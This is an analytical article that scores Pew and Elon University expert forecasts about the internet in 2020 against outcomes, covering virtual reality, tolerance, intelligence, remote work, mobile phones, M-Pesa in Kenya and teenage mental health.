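Counting challenges as disagreement would raise the panel's score. On social networks and trust, 27% challenged the statement and 20% disagreed, together outnumbering the 39% who agreed. The panel's answer on health care would also change from agree to disagree, by 41% to 39%, and its answer on civic involvement would be a tie. The panel would then have seven right under strict scoring, plus the tie. Many of the people who challenged a statement had seen what was wrong with it, so the usual count of agreement against disagreement probably understates how well they did.

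The people who wrote the statements had a large influence on these scores. In its notes on how it developed the questions, Elon University compared each statement with predictions from 1990 to 1995. The earlier forecasters leaned towards agreement on twelve of the fourteen subjects. They were divided on politics and on network security, which the online voting statement depended on, and the 2004 panel rejected the statements on those same two subjects. Some people were probably in both groups, since the first invitations went to names from the archive, but the match still suggests that the 2004 panel mostly repeated the conventional view of the early 1990s, on subjects that the archive had helped to supply.

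The drafters also decided how much change each statement required. Nearly every statement describes something new, so agreeing with it meant predicting change. Only the file-sharing statement says that something will "still be the case". The statement on fast home connections would probably have come true if it had said 75% of Americans rather than 90%. The statement on social networks probably would have too, if it had ended before mentioning trust and left out the words "far beyond what has traditionally been the case". With those edits, the panel would have had seven right under strict scoring instead of five, even though the experts knew no more about the future.

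## Surveys from 2006 to 2011 about life in 2020

Pew and Elon asked experts 33 questions about the year 2020 in four more surveys from late 2005 to 2011. The twenty scored here are one of the eight from 2011, six of the ten from 2010, and all those from 2006 and 2008 except the two about mobile networks and phones.

Anderson and Rainie collected 742 replies for the first of these surveys, *The Future of the Internet II* (2006). They invited people who had answered in 2004 and members of the organisations that run the internet. They based the survey's statements partly on comments from 2004 and partly on published forecasts by American intelligence analysts, the telephone company BT and others, so the panel was again judging ideas already in circulation. Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008) reports replies from 578 experts and 618 other people.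 On every statement, the share of experts who agreed was within four percentage points of the share of all respondents who agreed.

The answer options also changed. In 2004 people could challenge a statement, but in 2006 they could only agree, disagree or leave it blank, and no more than 7% left any one statement blank. In 2010 and 2011, they chose the more likely of two opposite futures. Anderson and Rainie warned in their report on the 2010 survey that many people who picked one future wrote that both were likely to some degree, or that they expected something else.

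### Twenty statements and their outcomes

The splits for 2006 and 2008 show the shares who agreed and disagreed. For 2010 and 2011, they show the share who chose the listed future and the share who chose its opposite. The 2010 splits on reading, gadgets, restrictions and anonymity cover all 895 respondents, while the other splits from 2008 onwards cover experts only. The figures on languages, internet use and shutdowns come from *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020), the organisers' own review of their forecasts.

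| Statement about 2020 | Split | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2006:** The internet levels the world, and English displaces some languages | 42%–57% | 61% of websites used English in 2020, but nearly half the world was offline in 2019 | Levelling: did not happen. Displacement: cannot be judged |
| Automated systems escape control and create irreversible dangers | 42%–54% | Some automated systems did serious harm, but people could still stop or change them | Did not happen |
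| Lives become more transparent, and the benefits outweigh the costs | 46%–49% | In 2019, 81% of Americans thought the risks of companies collecting their data outweighed the benefits | Transparency: happened. Net benefit: cannot be judged |
| Virtual reality raises productivity but addicts many people | 56%–39% | About 2% of users of Steam, a large online shop for PC games, had a headset in 2020 | Productivity: did not happen. Addiction: happened in part |
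| City-states, company cultures and other groups replace nations | 52%–44% | Nearly every country restricted entry at its borders in spring 2020 | Did not happen |
| People who refuse technology form a new culture, and some turn violent | 58%–35% | Arsonists attacked dozens of British phone masts in 2020 | New culture: did not happen. Violence: happened |
| **2008:** Tolerance grows, largely because of the internet | 32%–56% | American support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% in 2008 to 67% in 2020, but recorded hate crimes rose too | Attitudes: happened in part. Less hatred and strife: did not happen. Link: cannot be judged |
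| Strict copyright controls bill users and report offenders automatically | 31%–60% | YouTube detected copied material automatically, but American internet providers dropped their joint warning scheme in 2017 | Controls: happened in part. Billing and reporting: did not happen |
| People share more, become more forgiving, and read daily corrections of damaged reputations | 45%–44% | Facebook had 2.8 billion monthly users, but no major news site made such corrections a popular daily feature | Sharing: happened. Corrections: did not happen. Forgiveness: cannot be judged |
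| Most well-equipped users spend time in augmented or artificial worlds | 55%–30% | About 170 million people a day used Snapchat's augmented-reality effects | Happened in part |
| People commonly talk to computers and type on projected keyboards | 64%–21% | About a quarter of American adults owned a smart speaker, but projected keyboards remained a novelty | Talking: happened. Keyboards: did not happen |
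| Engineers refine the original internet instead of replacing it | 78%–6% | The internet still ran on protocols adopted in 1983 | Happened |
| Work and private time merge, willingly and for the better | 56%–29% | 71% of Americans who could work from home mostly did so in late 2020, against 20% before the pandemic | Merging: happened in part. Willingly: did not happen. Net benefit: cannot be judged |
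| **2010:** Internet use makes people more intelligent | 81%–16% | No study has isolated the internet's effect on intelligence | Cannot be judged |
| It is clear that the internet has improved reading, writing and knowledge | 65%–32% | Researchers still disagreed | Did not happen |
| Popular new gadgets often come "out of the blue" | 80% chose this | Nobody has measured how surprising a gadget is | Cannot be judged |
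| Most disputes over online information end with few restrictions | 61%–33% | Governments shut down the internet 213 times in 33 countries in 2019 | Did not happen |
| People can still communicate anonymously online | 55%–41% | Anonymous browsing worked in most countries, but China required real names | Happened in part |
| Online cooperation makes institutions much more efficient and responsive | 72%–26% | American business productivity grew by about 1% a year in the 2010s, half its long-run rate | Efficiency: did not happen. Responsiveness: cannot be judged |
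| **2011:** Western technology firms face penalties if they help autocrats suppress protest | 51%–34% | Apple removed a map app that Hong Kong protesters used in 2019 and faced no penalty elsewhere | Did not happen |

The statements on interfaces, network design and gadgets are mainly forecasts of technology. The rest are about how people, companies and governments would behave.

When the 2006 results appeared, the technology columnist Bradner (2006) thought most of the splits were too even to support conclusions, as he wrote in *What the Internet is and what some thought it would be*. The widest split was on a forecast of violence by people who reject technology, with 58% agreeing and 35% disagreeing. That forecast came true, but it took little foresight, since the Unabomber had already killed three people between 1978 and 1995. In 2011 a Mexican group opposed to nanotechnology injured two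 academics with a parcel bomb. Many of the arsonists who burned phone masts in Britain believed a false story, spread online, that 5G masts caused the coronavirus pandemic. The internet researcher Alex Halavais had doubted in 2006 that opponents of technological change could be effective without using information technology themselves.

Respondents read the statement on nations loosely. It said national boundaries would "completely blur", and 52% agreed, although many objected to the word "completely". The writer Fred Hapgood thought it would all happen, but closer to 2120. Sam Punnett, a researcher, joked that the corporation-based groupings "will still be called countries in 2020."

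### Technology beyond control

In the statement on autonomous technology, "intelligent agents and distributed control" would cut human input out of activities such as surveillance, security and tracking so completely that "technology beyond our control will generate dangers and dependencies". People would not recognise these "until it is impossible to reverse them".

For this forecast to come true, software had to be running some important activity without people by 2020, it had to cause a danger or a dependency, and people had to notice too late to undo it. Automation alone would not count, nor would an accident that led to a repair. The forecast is also hard to confirm by its deadline, because a scorer could not find a danger that nobody had noticed by December 2020. "Did not happen" therefore means that no such case is known.

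Several cases came close:

- **Share trading.** In May 2010 automated trading helped to wipe nearly a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. Prices mostly recovered the same day, and regulators introduced automatic pauses. Henry Potts of University College London had warned in 2006 that traders' software was already having effects nobody had planned.
- **Aircraft.** Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the software. In 2006 Alejandro Pisanty, a board member of ICANN, which oversees internet addresses, had joked that engineers had better put hydraulic steering back into aeroplanes.
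- **Advertising.** By 2020 software was tracking people across websites and choosing their advertisements in a fraction of a second, with nobody involved in the individual decisions. This is the closest match to the statement's "tracking systems". But in 2021 Apple began making apps ask permission before tracking people, and Facebook's owner expected to lose about $10 billion in a year as a result.

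Engagement-ranked feeds are a harder case. Companies could turn them off, but the experiment on X suggests that this may not undo their effects.

Many of those who disagreed were engineers and computer scientists, who objected to the words "impossible to reverse". Fred Baker, the chairman of the Internet Society, wrote that a computer would never be completely out of control until it could stop people from pulling its plug. Sociologists, officials and policy makers tended to take the statement more seriously. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, made a better argument than a simple "agree" or "disagree". She thought people always have control but often choose to give it up, as when an airline agent says the computer won't allow something. Her point explains why people rarely want to pull the plug, even though Baker was right that they could.

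Arent Greve, a Norwegian professor, gave one of the few probabilities in these surveys. He expected a milder version of the scenario and put the chance that such systems would develop at about 30%, which gives him a Brier score of 0.09.

Elon University's *Future of Internet II news release* (2006) listed "the rise of autonomous machines that operate beyond human control" among the predictions' themes, although 54% of the survey's respondents had disagreed with that statement.

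### Virtual and augmented reality

Respondents understood "virtual reality" differently, so the 56% who agreed with the 2006 statement were not all making the same forecast. Most of those who rejected it had in mind a three-dimensional simulation for all the senses, while many who agreed included online games such as *World of Warcraft* and said the prediction was already coming true.

With either meaning, most people in technically advanced places did not become more productive in virtual worlds than outside them. The claim about addiction was more accurate, if games on ordinary screens count as virtual worlds. In 2019 the World Health Organization adopted "gaming disorder" as a diagnosis, and typical estimates of its prevalence are 2% to 3%. That is many people worldwide, but far fewer than the "entire generation" that one respondent feared might opt out of the real world.

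An earlier forecast cited in Anderson and Rainie's report gave good reason for caution. In 1992 Jaron Lanier, who coined the term "virtual reality", and the researcher Frank Biocca predicted that shopping malls would have virtual-reality theatres by 2000, but there were none in 2006. The report also cited an estimate that online worlds had 10 to 27 million committed users and that this number was doubling every two years. Extending that trend would have been a poor guide, unlike in computing. Fifteen more years of such growth would have meant 1.8 to 4.9 billion users, but in 2020 the largest games of this kind, *Minecraft* and *Roblox*, each had between 100 and 200 million monthly players.

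Paul Saffo, who directed the Institute for the Future, bet that parents in 2020 would make children finish their virtual-reality simulations before going out to play. In the spring of 2020 many parents did make children finish their schoolwork on a screen first, though usually on a laptop rather than in virtual reality.

The 2008 statement on augmented reality, which adds digital images or information to a view of the real world, was easier to satisfy. It said that advanced organisations would need a presence in the "metaverse" and/or the "geoWeb", meaning online information tied to places. By 2020 restaurants needed to appear on online maps, but hardly any needed a presence in a virtual world. Vogels and colleagues concluded that the statement had not come true, because most people did not use augmented reality regularly. A fairer verdict is "happened in part", since the statement also covered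 maps and artificial worlds. Susan Mernit, a former Yahoo executive, predicted in 2008 that artificial worlds would appeal to "the geeks and the gamers among us" but were too far from the mainstream for many Americans.

### What the panels rejected

The panels were most accurate when they predicted that a change would not happen. In 2006 respondents doubted that English would displace other languages. Robin Lane, a philosopher in Brazil, explained that people add English to their native language without giving it up. David Clark of MIT, one of the internet's original architects, expected local languages to spread online and computers to handle simple translation. Google released its translation tool less than four weeks after the survey closed. Vogels and colleagues date Clark's statement to 2011 in their summary, and Elon University repeats that date, but Anderson and Rainie published the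 statement in 2006, so the forecast covered fourteen years rather than nine.

Website counts are a weak measure of which languages people use online. By one estimate, slightly more than 1% of sites were in Chinese in 2020, although about a fifth of internet users spoke it. These counts miss apps such as WeChat, where much of China's online activity takes place.

The 2008 panel was also right to doubt that the internet would bring less hatred and violence. Matt Gallivan, an analyst at National Public Radio, wrote, "People are people are people. And people are terrible." American police recorded 7,783 hate crimes in 2008 and 8,263 in 2020, though reporting is voluntary and incomplete. Wars killed more people in 2020 than in 2007, when the survey began. But America's violent crime rate was lower in 2020 than in 2008, although murders rose sharply in 2020.

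Some attitudes became more tolerant. Support for same-sex marriage grew faster than almost anyone had expected, and approval of marriage between black and white Americans also rose. Vogels and colleagues illustrated the decline of tolerance mainly with hate groups and online extremism, but Christine Boese, the sceptic they interviewed, told them that tolerance of groups once rejected by mainstream society had also increased. Nobody has established how much the internet contributed to either change.

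The panel correctly predicted that copy protection would not end piracy. Giulio Prisco, a technology executive, wrote that "You cannot stop a tide with a spoon", because people would always break the protection. But the panel mostly failed to foresee that cheap subscriptions would give most people less reason to pirate. By 2020, streaming brought in 83% of American revenue from recorded music.

### Intelligence

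The statement on intelligence had the most agreement in the table. It was a reply to "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", a 2008 article by Nicholas Carr, who argued that skimming web pages was weakening his ability to read deeply. Respondents could say either that the internet had made people smarter and better at making choices, and that Carr was wrong, or that it had not, that it might even be lowering IQs, and that Carr was right.

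The question had no option for people who expected little change, so the 81% includes people who thought only that Carr was exaggerating. Axel Bruns, an Australian media researcher, wrote that Google doesn't make people stupid any more than a library does, but that it doesn't automatically make them smarter either. Carr chose the second option but said that average IQ scores would not capture the effect. He expected people to become quicker at using information and worse at contemplation.

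IQ scores do not show whether the internet has made people more or less intelligent. In Norway, where the army tests nearly all young men, scores rose for decades and then fell among men born after 1975. The first of those men took the test in the early 1990s, before most Norwegians were online, so the internet cannot have started the decline. Studies of attention are also inconclusive. In 2020 Carr cited experiments from 2017 in which people did worse on tests of memory and reasoning when their phone was nearby, even if they were not using it. Other researchers repeated one of the experiments in 2022 and did not find the effect. Nobody has a measure of whether people make "better choices".

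Larry Press, a professor at California State University, wrote in 2010 that changes in emotion and personality would probably be more marked than changes in intelligence. His forecast was more interesting than the two in the survey, but he could not select it as an answer.

### Work in a pandemic year

The 2008 statement on work was that "few lines divide professional time from personal time, and that's OK". Professionals in rich countries would have "willingly eliminated" the boundary by 2020 and be better off for it. In December 2020, Vogels and colleagues judged that this had become "indisputably true", because the pandemic had driven many Americans to work entirely from home.

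The pandemic is evidence against part of the forecast. Governments and employers closed offices in March 2020, so people did not give them up willingly. People can also work at home without merging work with private life, for example by working only from nine to five.

The boundary between work and personal time did weaken for many people. A study of emails and meetings found that the working day of about three million people grew by 48 minutes in the first weeks of lockdown. It is doubtful that this was "OK". France had already responded to evening email with a law, in force from 2017, that required larger companies to negotiate a "right to disconnect" with their staff. But more than half of the Americans who could work from home told Pew in late 2020 that they wanted to keep doing so after the pandemic.

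Vogels and colleagues note that work was already spreading into the home by December 2019, on a smaller scale, so "happened in part" would have been a fair verdict on the statement even before the pandemic. It was still fair a year later, because the pandemic made the change larger but less voluntary. A scorer could call the statement a clear success in 2020 only by reducing it to "more people will work at home", and would then have to credit the pandemic, which the statement did not mention.

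### Were the forecasts "striking in their accuracy"?

A count of the panels' predictions for 2020 does not support Lee Rainie's claim, reported by Elon University, that most were "striking in their accuracy". Rainie helped to run the surveys and write the review. The statements on transparency, intelligence and gadgets are left out of the count because nobody can judge their central claims. The table shows scores for the other 17 under the strict and lenient rules used for the 2004 survey.

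| Who makes the calls | Right, strict scoring | Right, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The panels, all years | 5 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| The panels, 2006 and 2008 | 5 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Always agree, 2006 and 2008 | 1 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Always disagree, 2006 and 2008 | 11 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

As in 2004, the panels did no better under lenient scoring than someone who agreed with every statement. Under strict scoring, they had five successes. They correctly rejected the statements on English, autonomous technology, tolerance and copyright, and correctly forecast that the internet's basic design would survive. The experts accepted the statement on sharing and forgiveness by 45% to 44%, but all 1,196 respondents together rejected it by the same margin.

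The panels did worst on the paired futures. They chose the more hopeful future in all five pairs that can be scored, and only their choice on anonymity came true even in part. Some respondents may not have been forecasting. Anderson and Rainie noted that many who chose the future with few restrictions on information called it a "hope" rather than what they expected.

Vogels and colleagues reviewed eight topics, covering nine of the 33 questions, and their findings are more modest than Rainie's remark. They called the work forecast true and the doubts about English "somewhat accurate", and their evidence on tolerance favoured the sceptics. But they wrote that the statements on virtual and augmented reality had not come true, and neither had either of the two futures described for technology firms. They gave mixed evidence and no clear verdict on intelligence and institutions. Even if the remaining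 statement, on mobile networks, counts as a success, the total is four out of nine.

The review did not explain how its topics were chosen, and the choice could have produced almost any result. If a panel is right 15 times out of 33, someone can pick nine questions that it got right or nine that it got wrong. The selection seems to have made little difference here. Under strict scoring, the panels were right on two of the seven reviewed statements counted here and on three of the ten that the review left out. Under lenient scoring, the figures are four of seven and six of ten. The review omitted the embarrassing forecast about nations, but also the good forecasts about copyright and autonomous technology.

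The choice of interviewees probably did more to make the panels look accurate. Vogels and colleagues interviewed nine former respondents, including several whose doubts had held up well. On augmented reality they featured Mernit, although 55% of the experts had disagreed with her. On technology firms they chose Stowe Boyd, a consultant who had expected the web to fragment into regions with different rules, rather than someone from the 51% who expected penalties for helping autocrats. Hundreds of people commented on each survey, so someone had nearly always described 2020 well, but nobody in 2008 could have known that Mernit would be right.

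## Forecasts about mobile phones

Pew and Elon also gave their panels two statements about mobile phones in 2020, which the counts above exclude. Forecasts of phone ownership, use and social effects need to be kept separate, because someone could predict how many people would own a phone but not what they would do with it, or predict both but not how it would affect a family's savings or a teenager's sleep.

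### How many people would have one

According to an often-repeated story, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey in 1980 how many Americans would subscribe to a mobile phone service by 2000. In the version in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, McKinsey answered 900,000, and AT&T decided that mobile phones had little future. The United States had 109.5 million subscribers at the end of 2000, about 39% of the population, according to the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator. If the story is true, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 120.

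The count of subscribers is reliable, but the origin of the forecast is unclear. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors writing in the mid-1990s, attributed the same forecast of 900,000 to AT&T's own Bell Labs and dated it to about ten years earlier. *Wayne Perry* (2004), a set of notes on a talk about the industry's history, reports that AT&T expected up to a million. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the newsletter So What?, attributes the figure to McKinsey but describes it as a forecast for the whole world. No copy of the original seems to be public. These accounts show at most that someone working for AT&T in the early 1980s expected no more than about a million American subscribers by 2000.

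*Overestimating Wireless Demand* (Mehta and Musey, 2015) describes a similar case, the claim that piracy had cost America 750,000 jobs. The figure began as the upper end of a broad estimate, but people dropped the words "up to" and government agencies repeated it. Some of those agencies stopped only when the claim was nearly 25 years old.

Published forecasts from the period are more reliable evidence, and they were also too low. In August 1984, Leinster (1984), in *Mobile phones*, predicted in *Fortune* that there would be nearly a million American subscribers by 1990 even if prices didn't fall, but there were about 5.3 million. Hill (2020), in *#TBT*, reprints a 1999 trade newspaper account, according to which many early forecasters assumed that only 1% or 2% of people would ever subscribe. By 1993 the industry was joking about those mistakes, yet its analysts predicted 25 million subscribers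 by 1997, when the actual number was about 55 million.

CORDIS's *Mobile and personal communications* records a European Commission forecast from late 1994 that the European Union could have nearly 40 million mobile users by 2000 and about 80 million by 2010. At the end of 2000, Germany alone had about 48 million subscriptions, and the fifteen countries then in the Union had about 240 million. Some people had more than one subscription, but far too few to account for the difference.

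The Commission would have done better by extending its own figures. It reported that Europe had just over 11 million users, three million more than when it wrote a policy paper published that April, a rise of more than a third in about seven months. Growth at that rate for another six years would have given nearly 300 million users, which is too many, but much closer to the actual number than 40 million.

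In *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, written in about 1996, Kelly admitted to "a decade of getting it wrong". Kelly, who worked at the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, found that equipment makers, operators and consultancies had all consistently underestimated the market. Sales of a new product usually speed up and then slow down as the market fills. Mobile phones seemed to be following that pattern until 1993, when growth sped up again in nearly every country, for varying reasons. Germany had switched to digital networks, the Philippines had licensed new operators who cut prices, and Swedish shops had started selling handsets like any other household product.

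The early forecasters had also pictured a different product, a telephone that stayed in an executive's car, and a forecast of 900,000 might have been about right for that. Leinster's article was about "phones in cars", which cost about $2,500 each, and the head of the electronics chain Tandy thought few things sold to a mass market until they cost less than $1,000. Ten years later, Sheth and Sisodia report, operators were giving many phones away to people who signed a contract. Businesses bought 71% of the cellular phones sold in America in 1988, but by 1994 personal users slightly outnumbered business ones.

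Although early forecasts for mobile phones were too low, forecasters of the time had badly overestimated demand for videotex. Once it was widely known that the early phone forecasts had been too low, the errors changed direction. Mehta and Musey found that several prominent forecasts of mobile data traffic in the years before 2015 were too high. In 2010 the FCC predicted that by 2014 American operators would have 300 megahertz less radio spectrum than they needed. The operators coped without using any significant amount of the spectrum released after 2008, partly by adding masts and better equipment.

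### What people would use it for

According to the 2006 statement, by 2020 networks would work together perfectly and people everywhere would be able to get mobile service "at an extremely low cost". The panel agreed by 56% to 43%. The 2008 statement was that the phone would be the main internet connection for most people in the world, and experts agreed by 77% to 22%. Each statement combined several claims, which the table lists separately. The table's coverage figures and data prices come from Vogels and colleagues, who took the coverage figures from ITU. The number of people using the internet on phones comes from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

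| Claim about 2020 | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **2006:** Networks work together perfectly | Phones worked abroad, often at extra cost, and governments still shut networks down | Did not happen |
| Anyone anywhere can get mobile service | 93% of people lived within reach of a 3G signal or better | Happened in part |
| Service is extremely cheap | A gigabyte cost $0.88 on average in the Democratic Republic of Congo and $75.20 in Zimbabwe | Happened in part |
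| **2008:** The phone is most people's main connection | About 4 billion people, 51% of the world, used the internet on a phone, but some relied more on a computer | Happened in part |
| It is the only connection for a majority of people | Nearly half of the world's households had a computer | Did not happen |
| Most operators accept universal standards | Nearly every country had 4G networks built to the same standard | Happened |
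| The poorer three quarters of the world supply at least half of internet users | China and India alone supplied about a third | Happened |
| One Laptop per Child and similar schemes succeed | The project delivered about 3 million laptops, against hopes of 100 million or more | Did not happen |

Network coverage is a poor guide to internet use. ITU estimated that 46.4% of the world's people were not using the internet in 2019, but only about 7% lived beyond the reach of a 3G signal in 2020. Even if everyone without a signal was offline, that leaves about 39% of the world's people who lived within reach of one and did not use the internet. Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley and Google, allowed for this gap in the wording of his 2006 forecast. He correctly guessed that most people "could get on the network if they really wanted to", sometimes by sharing a phone.

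Price is one reason people stayed offline. In 2023, according to the ITU, a basic mobile data plan cost 8.6% of average income in low-income countries, compared with 0.4% in high-income ones. A UN commission had set a target of 2%. The sociology researcher Amit Kelkar gave two other reasons in Elon University's *The 2008 Survey*. Kelkar expected most poor people to have a phone but not use the internet on it, because the cheapest handsets would not be able to connect and because many people would lack the education or see no need. This forecast was too pessimistic about how many people would get online, but it accurately describes those who were still offline in 2020.

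The 2020 retrospective praised Louis Nauges, a French technology executive, for anticipating mobile connectivity. In 2006, Nauges wrote that "mobile internet will be dominant". In the same comment, he predicted that phones would hold no applications of their own and that most mobile networks would provide at least one gigabit per second "anywhere, anytime", about twenty times the typical speed in 2020.

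The forecast about poorer countries was less bold than it looks, because it predicted less than the existing trend implied. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III* (2008) shows that respondents read, before answering, that the poorer three quarters of the world had made up 5% of internet users in 1997 and just over 30% in 2005. If that trend continued in a straight line, the share would reach about 77% by 2020, but the forecast would be correct if it reached only 50%.

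The claim about standards deserves more credit, because even people who agreed with the rest of the statement doubted it. Michael Zimmer of Yale Law School pointed out that American operators had shown little interest in making their networks and phones compatible with others. The futurist Jamais Cascio called the rest of the statement "more-or-less a baseline scenario" but thought the claim about standards was optimistic. Many foreign phones could not use Verizon's older network, but two years later the company began moving to the standard that most of the world adopted.

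People who rejected the 2008 statement mostly objected to screen size. Peter Eckart, who worked in public health technology in Illinois, thought a phone would have to project a 15-inch display before most people could use it as their main connection. One respondent to Elon University's *The 2008 Survey* called even the new iPhone's screen too small for regular use. Others thought wireless links would always be too slow, and Michael Botein, an expert on telecommunications law, could not foresee them carrying live video without a breakthrough.

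These objections compared phones with computers, which most of the people in question didn't have. Megan Holbrook, who ran a web design company, had seen in the early 1990s how few telephone lines Tanzania had, and expected people there to skip wired internet just as they were skipping wired telephones. Charles Ess, who studied online culture, argued that phones would also do better than the laptop scheme, because using a laptop requires being able to read and to use a Roman keyboard, while nearly anyone can talk on a phone. Eckart also expected poorer people to rely on phones. That happened even in America, where 27% of adults in households earning under $30,000 used only a smartphone to go online in 2021, compared with 15% of all adults.

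In richer countries, the sceptics wrongly assumed that people would want to do the same things on a phone as at a desk. Phone screens grew, but the internet also changed to suit phones, with short messages, vertical video and applications operated with a thumb rather than a mouse.

The panel missed something similar in its forecast, scored above, that people would talk to their computers and type on projected keyboards. In the full wording, given by Elon University, the keyboard was for times when the owner of a small device would rather not talk aloud. Entering text on a small device was a real problem, and voice control solved only part of it, although 42% of American adults were using a voice assistant on their phones by 2017. "Air-typing", as the statement called it, never caught on because the iPhone, on sale for six months when the survey opened, already had a better solution, an on-screen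 keyboard that corrected typing errors.

The panels agreed with both statements about mobile phones. Part of each statement did not come true, so their answers were wrong under strict scoring but right under lenient scoring.

### Mobile money in Kenya

None of the surveys had a statement about sending money by phone, though the 2006 survey asked about a related subject. Respondents ranked four priorities for spending on communications technology, and Anderson and Rainie report that only 8% put first a secure international system for microcredit (very small loans). During the survey, the Kenyan operator Safaricom was testing a way to repay small loans by phone. Customers in the test also used it to send money to one another, and Safaricom launched it for that purpose as M-Pesa in March 2007.

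An M-Pesa customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who adds the amount to an account on the customer's phone. The customer sends some of it to a relative by text message, and the relative collects cash from another agent. Neither needs a bank account, and nobody has to carry cash across the country by bus.

Before the mobile money service M-Pesa, people were already using prepaid airtime to send money. A worker in the city could buy airtime and send the code to a relative in a village, who sold the minutes for cash. Howard Rheingold, who wrote about online communities, noted in the 2008 survey that people in Africa "turned paid telephone minutes into an ad-hoc, grassroots, e-currency". He was describing an existing practice, not forecasting M-Pesa, which had over a million customers before the survey began. Researchers funded by the British government had reported the practice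 in Botswana, Ghana and Uganda several years earlier. Rheingold did correctly forecast that poor people, once connected, would find their own ways "to relieve suffering or increase wealth". Charles Kenny, a World Bank economist, was also right in his more specific forecast that phones would be used for banking in developing countries.

M-Pesa's effect on poverty is harder to determine. The main study, by the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack, was published in *Science* in 2016. Because at least one person in 96% of Kenyan households used mobile money by then, they compared households that had gained many nearby agents between 2008 and 2010 with households that had gained few, rather than users with non-users. They looked at how about 1,600 of these households were living in 2014, and estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the country's total, out of extreme poverty.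 The gains were larger for households headed by women, and about 185,000 women had moved from farming into business. An earlier study by the same pair suggests one mechanism. After an illness or a bad harvest, M-Pesa users received more help from relatives and did not have to cut their spending, while other households did.

Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere criticized the 2016 study in the *Review of African Political Economy* in 2019. They argued that it ignored the many small businesses that fail, the existing traders who lose customers to new competitors, and the debts that Kenyans ran up once lenders could reach them by phone. They also objected that much of Safaricom's profit goes to foreign shareholders, and doubted that tiny businesses can lift a country out of poverty.

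The point about failed businesses only slightly weakens the poverty estimate, because Suri and Jack measured what households consumed, and a family whose shop had failed would show up as poorer. Losses to traders outside the areas with many new agents are a more serious gap. Debt is another, because phone lending was still new in 2014 and grew enormously afterwards. The estimate also depends on agents not having chosen places that were about to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack found no sign that they had, but this kind of comparison can't rule it out.

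A randomised experiment in Bangladesh avoids that last problem. Jean Lee, Jonathan Morduch and colleagues taught some very poor rural families, and their relatives working in the city, to use a similar service. After a year, the families who used it were receiving more money from the city, their consumption had risen by 7.5%, and fewer of them were extremely poor. The migrants sending the money reported worse health. Mobile money probably reduced poverty in Kenya, though the 2% figure is much less certain.

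### Phones and teenagers' mental health

The closest any of these surveys came to asking about depression or anxiety was in 2011, when respondents chose between two futures for 2020, neither of which mentioned them. In the first, the brains of teenagers and young adults would be "wired" differently from those of people over 35, with good results. In the second, young people would be distracted, poor at talking face to face, and dependent on the internet and mobile devices in unhealthy ways. Respondents preferred the first by 55% to 42%. In reply to the 2008 statement about phones, a couple of respondents worried about shrinking attention spans, but the replies were mostly about screens, prices and networks.

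Researchers had raised concerns about emotional harm from the internet, though not from phones. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that people in Pittsburgh, including teenagers, became slightly lonelier and more depressed the more they used their first home internet connection. When the team followed up a few years later, most of the harm had disappeared, which may have made the worry seem settled. In 2010 Cascio argued that the internet was making people cleverer. He told Vogels and colleagues in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion because futurists thought of it as a tool for information rather than for dealing with other people.

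The worry that smartphones were causing depression in teenagers became widespread mostly because the two rose at the same time. About 8% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2010, according to the government's annual survey, and about 20% did in 2021. Over roughly the same years, smartphone ownership among American teenagers rose from a minority to nearly all. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt argue that phones and social media caused much of the rise in depression by displacing sleep and time with friends, and by exposing girls in particular to constant comparison.

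The timing suggests that phones may have contributed to teenage depression, but it leaves room for other explanations. Depression among American teenagers fell to about 15% by 2024, even though they still used phones. That is still nearly twice the 2010 level, and the pandemic had presumably raised the peak. Some other measures rose partly because of how hospitals keep records. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie traced much of the increase in suicide-related hospital visits among young people in New Jersey to new screening and coding rules. Those rules can't explain the answers teenagers gave in surveys.

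Studies that compare heavy and light users find a link between use and lower well-being, but researchers dispute its size. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, using data on 355,358 adolescents, calculated in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a tiny correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that the calculation combined social media with television and girls with boys, and they found a clearly stronger link for girls' social media use. Whatever its size, the link may arise because unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time on their phones.

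Experiments deal with that objection, but few have involved teenagers:

- **Facebook's arrival at colleges.** Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook earlier and later, between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations, a small amount. Hardly any of them had a smartphone, so the harm came from the site.
- **Leaving social media.** Before the 2020 election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid thousands of adult users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.
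- **Blocking the internet on phones.** Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 adults to do this for two weeks, while leaving calls and texts on. Mental health improved, and so did sustained attention, by about as much as people normally lose in ten years of ageing. Many participants did not keep the block on throughout, and all had volunteered to try it.
- **Phone rules at school.** Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 30 English secondary schools and found no better mental well-being where phones were restricted. Pupils in those schools did not use their phones noticeably less over the whole week.

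Together, these results make it likely that social media does some harm to the average user, but they do not show that it caused the rise in teenage depression. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not support blaming social media for changes in adolescent health across the population. The verdict on that causal claim is therefore still "cannot be judged".

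Haidt's best reply is that experiments on individuals miss effects on the group. A girl who deletes Instagram while her friends keep it loses touch with them, but if they all deleted it, they might start meeting again. The harm would then be a second-order effect, and researchers could not detect it by taking the phone from one person at a time. The experiments on political feeds had the same weakness.

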